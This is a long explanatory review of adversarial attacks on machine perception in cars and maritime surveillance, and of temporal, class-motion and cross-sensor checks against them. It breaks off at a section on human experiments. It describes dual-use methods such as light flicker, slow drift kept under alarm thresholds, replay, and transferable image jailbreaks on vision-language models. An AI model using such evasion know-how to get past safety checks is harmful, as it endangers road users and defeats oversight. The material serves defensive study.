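# Deceptive inputs that fool both machine and human perception, and what checking over time can catch

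## How machines and people recognise a scene, and how it can be faked

Recognition systems turn data from cameras, microphones and other sensors into descriptions of the world, such as that the object ahead is a stop sign or the caller is a known customer. Most current systems use neural networks, which are statistical models that engineers fit to large collections of labelled examples. A network can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and an attacker can cause such errors on purpose by altering the input. The altered input is usually called an *adversarial example*. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of software that watches for recognition errors during operation, defines it as an intentional change to ordinary data that makes a model fail with high confidence.

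Other deceptions don't involve tampering with the image. A boat can carry dummies so that it looks like a crewed fishing boat, and a fraudster can play a recorded voice down a telephone line. People often miss these deceptions too. One group of defences therefore uses more than a single image, testing whether the recognised object persists, whether it moves plausibly and whether a second sensor also detects it. What these tests can catch depends on where the false information enters.

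### One stop sign, from the sensor to the brakes

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied a car driving at 25 mph towards a stop sign. They used printed signs on a real road and a simulated car, so there are measurements for most of the stages.

The car's camera turns light into a grid of pixel values, called a frame, many times a second. The car may also carry a lidar, which sends out infrared laser pulses and returns a cloud of three-dimensional points, and a radar, which uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, bearing and speed. According to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, cameras supply the detail that gives a scene its meaning, lidar gives precise depth, and radar keeps working in fog and rain. In a simple camera, a sign's width in the image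 is *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the focal length, *L* the sign's real width and *D* its distance. A sign therefore looks half as wide at 40 m as at 20 m, and a car approaching it at a steady speed records far more frames in which it looks small than frames in which it looks large.

A *detector* takes in one frame and returns a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object. A *classifier* takes a picture already cropped to one object and returns only the label. Sign-reading systems often chain the two, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. The detector finds the sign and the classifier identifies it.

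Detection depends heavily on distance. When Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign, version 2 of the widely used YOLO detector found it in every frame within 10 m, in 71% of frames between 10 and 15 m, in 31% between 15 and 20 m, and in none beyond that. Version 3 found it in every frame out to 20 m and in 80% of frames between 20 and 25 m. A detector can therefore repeatedly find and lose an unaltered sign before detecting it steadily, so a check that treated every gap as suspicious would raise frequent false alarms.

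The *tracker* is the first part of this standard design to use information from earlier frames. It matches the boxes in the current frame to its existing *tracks*, each of which records one object's position and identity across successive frames. A common method, the Kalman filter, uses a track's past position and speed to predict where the box should be now. The tracker matches that prediction to a new detection, and the filter corrects its estimate. The tracker opens a track once an object has been detected in *H* consecutive frames and deletes it after *R* consecutive frames without a detection. Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system, sets *H* to 3 and *R* to 5, while one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second and 25 mph, five missed frames last a quarter of a second, in which the car travels less than 3 m. Forty missed frames last two seconds, in which it travels 22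 m.

The system then combines data from its sensors, a step called *fusion*, although some systems do this before tracking. Early fusion merges raw data before detection, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own boxes. The system then projects the lidar boxes into the image and counts a lidar box and a camera box as one object if they overlap by more than a set threshold. Neither method helps much with stop signs. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that sign reading depends mainly on the camera, whereas obstacle detection can draw on several sensors. A lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, but not what the plate means. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple laser used for emergency braking cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

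The last stage is the decision, in which a planner uses the tracked objects and the car's own position to set a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking. The car in a study by Wang and colleagues needs about 15 m to stop at 30 mph and about 20 m at 35 mph, so it must have a live track of the sign while it is still that far away. They tested five pairings of a printed attack with a detector. The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but in the cases where the simulated car stopped for a clean sign, it never crossed the stop line under attack at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The tracker had always picked up the sign in time. When they redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points.

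The best of the original attacks had an average miss rate of 71% over nine distance bands, but by the same measure YOLO version 2 missed even the *clean* sign 66% of the time, because it found nothing beyond 20 m. The simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame, at the measured rate. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, since glare or a bad angle lasts longer than one frame, and the tracker deletes a track after a long run of misses. The simulation's result of zero may therefore make the tracker look more reliable than it is.

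Some cars don't have these separate stages. *End-to-end* systems use one learned model to turn images into driving commands. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) gives Tesla's Full Self-Driving as a camera-only example. Such a model does not have to produce the boxes, labels and tracks that many consistency checks use as input.

People recognise a scene less systematically, using context and experience. A driver sees the sign for several seconds, knows that stop signs stand at junctions, and expects pedestrians to move at walking pace. Man, Muller and colleagues note in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that such knowledge seems intuitive to humans, while ordinary detection and tracking software predicts an object's class and its motion separately. But people have limited attention. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, a study of port defence, Reifschneider (2026) cites a simulated CCTV watch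 in which two-thirds of operators missed a salient event inside their own field of attention, and experienced staff did no better than novices.

### Where the false information enters

In **digital alteration**, the attacker changes the stored pixel values after the sensor has captured the image. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a limit called the perturbation size, or epsilon (ε), on a scale of 0 to 255. Given an image *x*, the attacker looks for a change δ with max|δ| ≤ ε such that the network labels *x* + δ differently from *x*. This kind of attack is the easiest to study, though it is also the hardest to carry out on a moving car. Man and colleagues leave it out of their threat model because someone with that much access could rewrite the system's output directly.

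**Printed patches** are placed in the scene itself, as stickers on a sign or posters that replace its whole face. The attacker can change the colours freely within a small area, but the pattern has to work across distances and angles. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish *hiding attacks*, which make a real sign go undetected, from *appearing attacks*, which make a system detect a sign that is not there. The difference matters for systems that remember what they have detected. They write that ordinary tracking keeps a lost object for under three seconds, while sign readers in cars on sale remember a sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who cannot inspect the target system must rely on *transfer*, the tendency of an input made to fool one system to fool another.

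**Projections, displays and stray light** need no lasting change to the object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80. It also describes electronic displays that showed a false pedestrian, which can make a car brake hard. Attackers can also switch light on and off quickly. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, mentions a projector attack that worked in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors.

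**False sensor signals** bypass the visible scene. Well-timed laser pulses can add lidar points where nothing stands, radio signals can do something similar to radar, and sound can shake a camera's stabiliser until the picture blurs. This is *spoofing* in the narrow sense; the word also covers staged scenes such as the projected figure above. Zhang and colleagues judge that modern sensors and robust detectors still make it difficult to fake a lidar object closer than 5 m, the range at which a false obstacle would force hard braking.

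**Disguise** makes a real object look like something else. The camera and tracker work properly, and the images accurately show a misleading object. Reifschneider's example is the uncrewed attack boat. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage, and some of the craft carried dummies.

**Replayed and synthetic faces or voices** instead make the recogniser wrongly infer that the person is present, though it may match the likeness correctly. A replay uses a genuine photograph or recording, while a synthetic input comes from a generative model. One countermeasure is *challenge-response*, in which the system changes the scene unpredictably, for example by flashing a light, and checks that the input reacts as a real scene would.

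### Three senses in which people miss it too

Papers on these attacks often remark that humans would not notice, and the remark covers three quite different situations.

Sometimes people miss the alteration and still name the object correctly. Gupta and Passerone describe traffic signs that classifiers misread because of imperceptible pixel changes spread over the whole image. A driver looking at such a stop sign still reads "stop" and stops, without noticing the tampering. Researchers often assume that people will not notice such changes. Man and colleagues say researchers limit pixel changes so that human users will not detect the noise, but confirming this would require showing viewers the images and asking them.

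People sometimes make the same mistake as the machine. The boat with dummies aboard is the clearest example, and Reifschneider writes that physical disguise can mislead both cameras and lookouts. That is plausible given how the boats have operated, but the study did not test whether lookouts were fooled by a disguised boat. It assumes the camera has labelled the boat benign and tests what motion can add. To establish a shared mistake, an experiment has to show that people asked to identify the object give the same wrong answer as the machine.

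Sometimes the human senses cannot register the signal at all. Guo and colleagues lit a traffic sign with a lamp that flickered faster than the eye can follow, a limit they put at 50 to 90 flashes a second. Most car cameras expose an image row by row, so the flicker appears in the image as coloured stripes. In their tests, the classifier misread the sign in up to 94% of frames as the car passed, while a person at the roadside would see an ordinary lamp and an ordinary sign. Infrared works similarly. Human sight ends at about 760 nm, but *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that typical car camera sensors are sensitive to wavelengths of 780 to 1,000 nm. Microphones can likewise pick up ultrasound, which people cannot hear.

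Evidence for one of these doesn't count as evidence for another. A viewer who misses faint noise in a photograph might still tell an attack boat from a fishing boat. The flicker result concerns the speed of the eye, not human judgement. They also need different remedies, since a filter that blocks infrared does nothing about a disguise. Many attacks fit none of the three. Human drivers can often detect camouflage attacks on signs, according to *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, and *The Outline of Deception* says a covered sign is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

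### The checks, and the evidence about them

A *temporal consistency check* tests whether successive observations fit together as views of one real scene. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a sign that fails the check because it reads "stop" for three frames and "speed limit" from the fourth. An object also fails if it suddenly appears, vanishes or jumps, which are the cues listed in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026).

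A *class-motion check* is a temporal check of whether an object moves the way its assigned class normally does. In PercepGuard, built by Man and colleagues, a second network predicts the object's class from the sequence of boxes alone, and the system raises an alarm if that prediction differs from the detector's label.

A *cross-sensor check* tests whether two different sensors report the same scene. The simplest form is Reifschneider's radar presence check, which raises an alarm when radar is tracking an object where the camera detects nothing.

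The disguised boat passes the presence check because camera and radar both detect a boat. It also passes a plain temporal check, because it is a solid object that moves continuously. Only a class-motion check might catch it, and only if the boat does something that fishing boats rarely do. With the flickering lamp, Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the false reading stable from frame to frame, because a changing reading might alert an anomaly detector. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the input to pass it is an *adaptive attacker*, and tests against less informed attackers reveal little about how well a check would work against an adaptive one. Two figures describe a check's performance: its *detection rate*, the share of attacks it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of genuine inputs it flags.

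The evidence comes in several kinds. Mathematical argument can show what follows if errors are independent or share a cause, but not which of these holds on a given road. Experiments on people measure whether they notice something or can name it. Recorded video provides enough genuine traffic to measure false-alarm rates, but nothing in a recording reacts to what the car does. Physical tests use real lenses and weather, usually over few runs, and simulation can include attacks that would be too dangerous to perform. Accident investigations and tests of products on sale examine systems as people use them, often without access to the software. Some kinds of system have been tested much less than others. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines data from its sensors.

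## Theory: why one frame can mislead, and what more frames and sensors add

A change too faint for a person to notice can reverse a classifier's answer. Researchers have offered several explanations, which have different implications for whether a check using the next frame or a second network is likely to repeat the mistake.

### How small changes add up

The simplest recognition system is a linear score. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and returns one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Raising an input that has a positive weight pushes the score up, and so does lowering an input that has a negative weight. If the attacker matches the sign of every weight, the score moves by

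ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Image classifiers often take in 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01, changing each number by 2 on the scale of 0 to 255 (2/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) can lower the score by (2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, about 11.8. In a logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a score of +5 gives the right label a probability of 99.3%. Lowering the score by 11.8, to −6.8, reduces that probability to 0.1%.

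Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because their positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of ε × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The deliberate change has an effect 388 times as large as that. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution. A classifier can therefore label a grainy picture correctly and still get a cleaner-looking one wrong.

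In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this account when others blamed the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. They began with a linear model, a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily.

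For a neural network, they used the slope of its error with respect to each pixel in place of the weights, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on digits with random changes of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes cancel.

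*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image. It found that the original and altered images lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction. This is a real problem for the claim that networks fail because they are too linear, but less of one for the arithmetic, because the score can keep rising along a path that crosses many boundaries. The figure of 11.8 is exact for a linear score, but for a network it only illustrates how a large number of tiny effects can add up.

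### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks use patterns people can't see because those patterns help them get the label right. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, and write the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Many features might be useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using these fragile features.

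Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

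That result has a possible flaw. The new labels were random, and a little information from ordinary visible features may have leaked through the alterations. Goh measured this effect in a published comment. A stricter version of the experiment mostly fixes the problem. Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Any leak of visible information would now lower the score, yet the network still classified 43.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The figure was 64.4% for a larger set of photographs drawn from ImageNet.

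This could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably pick up similar fragile features, and an input that exploits those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, though five designs is a small sample.

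The theory does not cover every case. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are only one cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to the word "features". They found the patterns useful for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, but much less useful for methods that learn from unlabelled images, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) instead treats them as real regularities in natural images that people can't use. It also cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's wrong label more often than chance.

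For defence, which systems share a weakness matters more than whether the features behind it count as real. Two sign readers trained in the same way can share a shortcut as easily as a genuine feature. Li and colleagues' finding suggests that a second system with different training might make different mistakes. But they also trained encoders without labels on images that contained mainly robust features, and standard attacks still broke most of them, so different training may change a system's weaknesses without removing them.

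*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a more recent explanation, based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. For instance, three directions spread evenly over a flat plane lie 120° apart, and one unit of any of them registers as minus half a unit on each of the other two. An attacker can use this overlap to change one feature indirectly, by changing others. Correlations in the training data shape how the directions are arranged, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. The experiments used networks with deliberately narrow layers to force the overlap. They show that overlap is enough to create the vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, or how much of a large commercial model's vulnerability comes from it.

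Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also have this problem. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports attacks that transfer well to the leading models without access to their inner workings. An earlier conference paper reported failures to find image "jailbreaks" that transfer between such models. The two results may be compatible, because a jailbreak has to make a model produce content that it would otherwise refuse, which is harder than making it describe a picture wrongly. Whether attacks transfer for one kind of error is weak evidence of whether they transfer for another.

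### Mistakes in noise imply mistakes nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reach a similar conclusion from geometry, without asking what the network has learned. Take a photograph, make many copies, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. If the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, and a flat boundary separates right from wrong answers, then the nearest error to the original photograph lies at distance

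*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. Distance here means straight-line distance over all the pixel values together, which is a different measure from the limit ε on each pixel.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of those copies, the formula puts an error only 0.23 from the original, more than twenty times closer. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, would increase that distance only to about 0.48.

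The boundary of a real network isn't flat, so they compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors that a search could find. For a photograph of a panda, the classifier misread 0.1% of the noisy copies, which lay about 31 from the original, as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search for that particular mistake found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted 0.081, and a search for one particular mistake found one at 0.159. The prediction for a single image can be much too large or too small, although most of the measurements across the test images were close to the formula.

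The mathematical result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only the noisy copies. If the classifier misreads a share μ of them, and μ is below a half, then at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. For clean photographs, the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small deliberate changes rests on measurement. The link did not hold for one model, a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, which withstood such changes but did no better in noise.

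Some theorists have gone further and tried to prove that every imperfect classifier must have errors close to most inputs. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, collects several such proofs, which rely on a property of certain high-dimensional distributions. In these distributions, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't vanishingly small, including the region of errors. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reply that natural images may not be distributed like that. If natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, a robust classifier can exist, and the robustness of human vision suggests that one might exist. Their result doesn't show how to train such a classifier for road scenes. It also doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues, who describe classifiers that make mistakes on noisy inputs, as current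 ones do.

### What repetition adds

Suppose a detector is wrong in 30% of frames and the system takes a majority vote over nine frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong only when at least five frames are wrong, which has a binomial probability of 9.9%. If instead one cause, such as glare that lasts for the whole approach, makes all nine frames right or wrong together, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single frame.

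Most real cases fall in between. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two frames, from 0 for no relation to 1 for frames that always fail together. If one frame's error has variance *v*, the average over *N* frames has variance (*v*/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). The average is therefore as precise as one taken over

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent frames. This number is the *effective sample size*.

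| Frames | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

However many frames the system collects, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, that makes ten frames at most.

The formula gives the variance of an average, not the exact error of a majority vote. Two imaginary detectors with the same effective sample size, 1.8, can therefore have different vote errors. Both are wrong in 30% of frames, and in both the correlation between any two frames is 0.5. In half of the first detector's approaches, all nine frames are right or all nine are wrong; in the other half, the frames err independently. Its majority vote is wrong about 20% of the time. In the second, each approach has its own error rate, which follows a beta distribution and is usually very high or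 very low, and the frames err independently at that rate. Its majority vote is wrong about 28% of the time.

The value of more frames also depends on whether the correlation between them fades, as it does when glare passes or a shadow moves off the sign. If the correlation between two frames falls by a tenth with each frame that separates them, 100 frames carry about as much information as six independent ones, and 1,000 frames about as much as 53. Looking for longer still helps, but each added frame counts for only about a nineteenth of an independent one.

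The correlation doesn't fade if the disguise stays the same. Suppose a camera labels a real fishing boat "fishing boat" in 95% of frames, and does the same for an attack boat carrying nets and dummies. Each new frame with that label is equally likely whether the boat is hostile or not. If one boat in a thousand was hostile before the camera looked, the probability is still one in a thousand after an hour of video. More frames only confirm what the boat looks like. A closer view or a change in the boat's behaviour might help, because it can provide observations that are more likely under one explanation than the other.

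Adding a sensor also helps less when its errors are correlated with those of the first. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. Two networks that read the same camera image are an even weaker pair if they have learned the same fragile features, because an attack designed to fool one can also fool the other.

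### When a system remembers what it has detected

A vote gives every frame equal weight, whereas the sign memory in some cars on sale can act on a single detection. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make a false sign appear to such a system, but hiding a real sign requires success at every moment the car could read it.

Suppose there are 20 such moments and success at one doesn't affect success at another. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The appearing attack is therefore about seven times as likely to succeed overall, even though its success rate in a frame-by-frame test is one-ninth as high.

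In their study of commercial sign readers, Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into formulas that use ordinary test data. Let *d* be the distance at which the system can first read a sign, *v* the speed of the car, and *t* the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) moments. A sign that is readable from 40 m, a car travelling at 10 m per second and a storage time of 0.2 seconds would give the 20 moments used above. If *f*ⱼ is the attack's success rate at moment *j*, then

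hiding: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ).

They also prove that an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack with the same success rate at each moment, because the hiding attack must succeed at every moment and the appearing attack only at one or more. With five moments and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and appearing 97%. This difference is lost when success is averaged over frames. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but against a system with memory, a hiding attack with that record never works and an appearing attack always does. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks with their formula, some with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less.

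Those low figures come from multiplying the rates, which assumes that the moments are independent. The formula can account for an attack that works better at 10 m than at 30 m, but not for light that happens to suit the attacker throughout the approach. If all 20 moments succeed or fail together, the hiding attack in the example works 90% of the time instead of 12%, and the appearing attack 10% of the time instead of 88%. Correlated errors help the hiding attack because it has to succeed at every moment, and hurt the appearing attack because it has to succeed only once. The success rate per moment is therefore not enough to determine the overall rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 90% for hiding and from 10 to 100% for appearing.

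Trackers keep a shorter history. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second, in which a track opens after six consecutive detections and closes after 60 consecutive misses. An attack with an independent 98% chance of hiding an object in each frame has only a 30% chance of hiding it for 60 frames in a row. The opening rule also makes it harder to create a false object, because the attack must make it appear in six consecutive frames.

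False alarms build up in the same way. If a check examines 20 frames a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, about 18% of seconds will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. A system that warned the driver at the first alarm would therefore give false warnings too often. Practical checks ignore small or isolated discrepancies for this reason, so an attack that causes only such discrepancies can go undetected.

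### Drift that stays under the threshold

A tracker accepts a new detection only if it falls within a set distance, called the *gate*, of the predicted position. The gate rejects a parked car that suddenly jumps 2 m sideways, but it has to be wide enough to admit ordinary measurement error. Suppose it admits errors of up to half a metre, and an attacker shifts the car's apparent position by 0.02 m per frame. Each shift is well within the gate, but at 10 frames a second the shifts add up to 2 m after 10 seconds, enough to make the car appear to move from the kerb into the traffic lane.

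The tracker's correction step makes this easier. After some frames of steady drift, a Kalman filter will estimate that the car is moving sideways at 0.2 m per second. Its predictions then follow the false position, and the discrepancy shrinks towards zero. Jia and colleagues exploited this correction step in recorded driving video, using larger shifts.

A *cumulative-sum alarm* is the usual remedy for small errors that persist. It keeps a running total *S* of the discrepancies *e* between prediction and measurement, after subtracting an allowance *k* for ordinary noise:

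*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*e*ₜ| − *k*).

The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold *h*. Take an allowance of 0.05 m and a threshold of 0.5 m, and suppose that the discrepancy equals the whole of each frame's shift. A drift of 0.06 m per frame adds 0.01 m to the total each time and triggers the alarm after about five seconds, when the false position is already 3 m out. A drift of 0.02 m per frame never triggers it, because the total stays at zero. Reducing the allowance would catch slower drift but cause more false alarms from ordinary noise. More generally, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out that when sensors are noisy, it is not straightforward to tell an attack from the noise.

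A better reference helps more than a finer threshold. The gate and the cumulative sum both compare a detection with a prediction that the attacker has already influenced. If the reference is instead something the attacker cannot influence, such as a mapped kerb or a position from a second sensor, the error after 10 seconds is the full 2 m, and almost any threshold would catch it. A class-motion check might catch it sooner, because parked cars do not move sideways.

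### Replayed input and unpredictable challenges

A replay is harder to catch because every frame is genuine. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes the standard version in industrial control. The attacker records sensor readings and later feeds them back in place of the live ones while interfering with the machinery. If the plant was running steadily in both periods, the recording has the right noise and motion, so a check that only monitors the readings will pass it for as long as the recording lasts.

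Mo and Sinopoli studied this problem in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009), and a line of research has grown around it, including *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017). In physical watermarking, the system adds a small random signal to its own commands. A live plant responds to the signal just sent, whereas a recording contains the response to an old one.

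A simplified case shows why this works. At each step, the system adds a random amount *c*ₜ with variance *U*, and the sensor reading contains *c*ₜ plus noise with variance σ². The system then subtracts *c*ₜ from the reading, which leaves only the noise if the reading is live. If the reading is a recording from τ steps earlier, the remainder also contains *c*ₜ₋τ − *c*ₜ, which raises the variance from σ² to σ² + 2*U*. If *U* is half of σ², the variance doubles.

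To test for that, the system can square 50 successive remainders, add the squares and divide the sum by σ². The result averages 50 for live readings and 100 for a replay. If the noise and the random signal both follow a bell curve and the recording is more than 50 steps old, an alarm set at 75 catches about 90% of replays and goes off in about 1.3% of tests of live readings. At ten readings a second, each test takes five seconds. A stronger random signal would make detection faster or more reliable, but it would also disturb the plant more. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, choose the signal by optimising the trade-off between detection and control performance. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) likewise evaluates a scheme by its detection rate and how much it degrades control.

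Challenge-response with a flashing lamp applies the same idea to a camera. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off in each of ten intervals, an old recording will match all ten by chance once in 1,024 attempts on average. In practice, the lamp has to be visible against daylight, and its reflection in a live scene will sometimes be too faint to detect.

An attacker who can detect the flash and render a suitable reflection before the next frame will pass the check, so the protection depends on the attacker's equipment being too slow to do this. A challenge also establishes only that the scene is live, so a fishing boat with dummies aboard would pass because it reflects a searchlight as any solid boat should.

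### How many sensors an attacker must corrupt

Even if an attacker completely controls some sensors, the honest ones may be enough to work out the true state of the world. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) derives an exact limit for a simple class of systems. The state *x* is a list of *n* numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes by a known rule, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ. The *p* sensors give readings *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *e*ₜ, where the attack *e*ₜ is zero for an honest sensor and can be anything for a corrupted one.

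An observer can recover the starting state despite any *q* corrupted sensors if and only if every two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the observation. Suppose that two states, A and B, produce different readings on exactly 2*q* sensors. The true state is A, and the attacker makes *q* of those sensors read as they would under B. The readings are then the same as if B were true and the attacker had corrupted the other *q* sensors, so no method of analysis can tell the two cases apart.

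There are only *p* sensors, so 2*q* must be smaller than *p*, which means the attacker must control fewer than half of them. Three or four sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, and five can tolerate two. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost every system of this kind reaches this limit after *n* time steps. Further steps never increase the number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. For a state with one position and one speed, readings after the second add no protection.

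Detecting an attack is easier than undoing it. If two sensors that should agree don't, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. Even where recovery is possible in principle, finding the corrupted sensors can be slow. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) describes this as a combinatorial problem, and with nine corrupted sensors among twenty there are 167,960 combinations to consider. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method that replaces the exact search with an easier optimisation problem.

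The model's assumptions fit traffic poorly. It has no noise, so further readings soon stop helping, whereas real sensors need repeated readings to average out their noise. It also requires an exact linear rule of motion, which pedestrians don't follow. Finally, it assumes that the same sensors stay under attack throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation, but that reasoning doesn't cover a projector that flashes for a tenth of a second. The 2015 work on noisy sensors relaxes the no-noise assumption. In its example with three noisy sensors, any one of which an attacker may control, the method still identifies two that the system can rely on.

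Counting every device can also give the wrong total, because the condition counts only sensors whose readings would differ between the two states. Only the camera's readings change with the wording of a road sign, so a car that also has a lidar and a radar still cannot tolerate any corrupted sensor when reading the sign. A single physical object that misleads both the camera and the lidar counts as two corrupted sensors.

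The bound does not cover disguises, because a disguise corrupts no sensor. If an attack boat and a fishing boat look alike and hold the same course, every camera and radar reading is the same for both, so the defender cannot use those readings to tell them apart, even when every sensor is uncorrupted. Unless the boats move differently, the defender needs a sensor that measures something the disguise does not reproduce, such as the body heat of a crew.

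## Experiments on people: altered images, brief glimpses and slow changes

Networks that learn the same fragile features tend to make the same mistakes. People learn to see differently, so an alteration designed for a network might not affect them. If it doesn't, a person watching the same camera feed could catch many of the network's errors. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether these alterations affect people, and the results depend heavily on how long people look and what the experimenters ask them.

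### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

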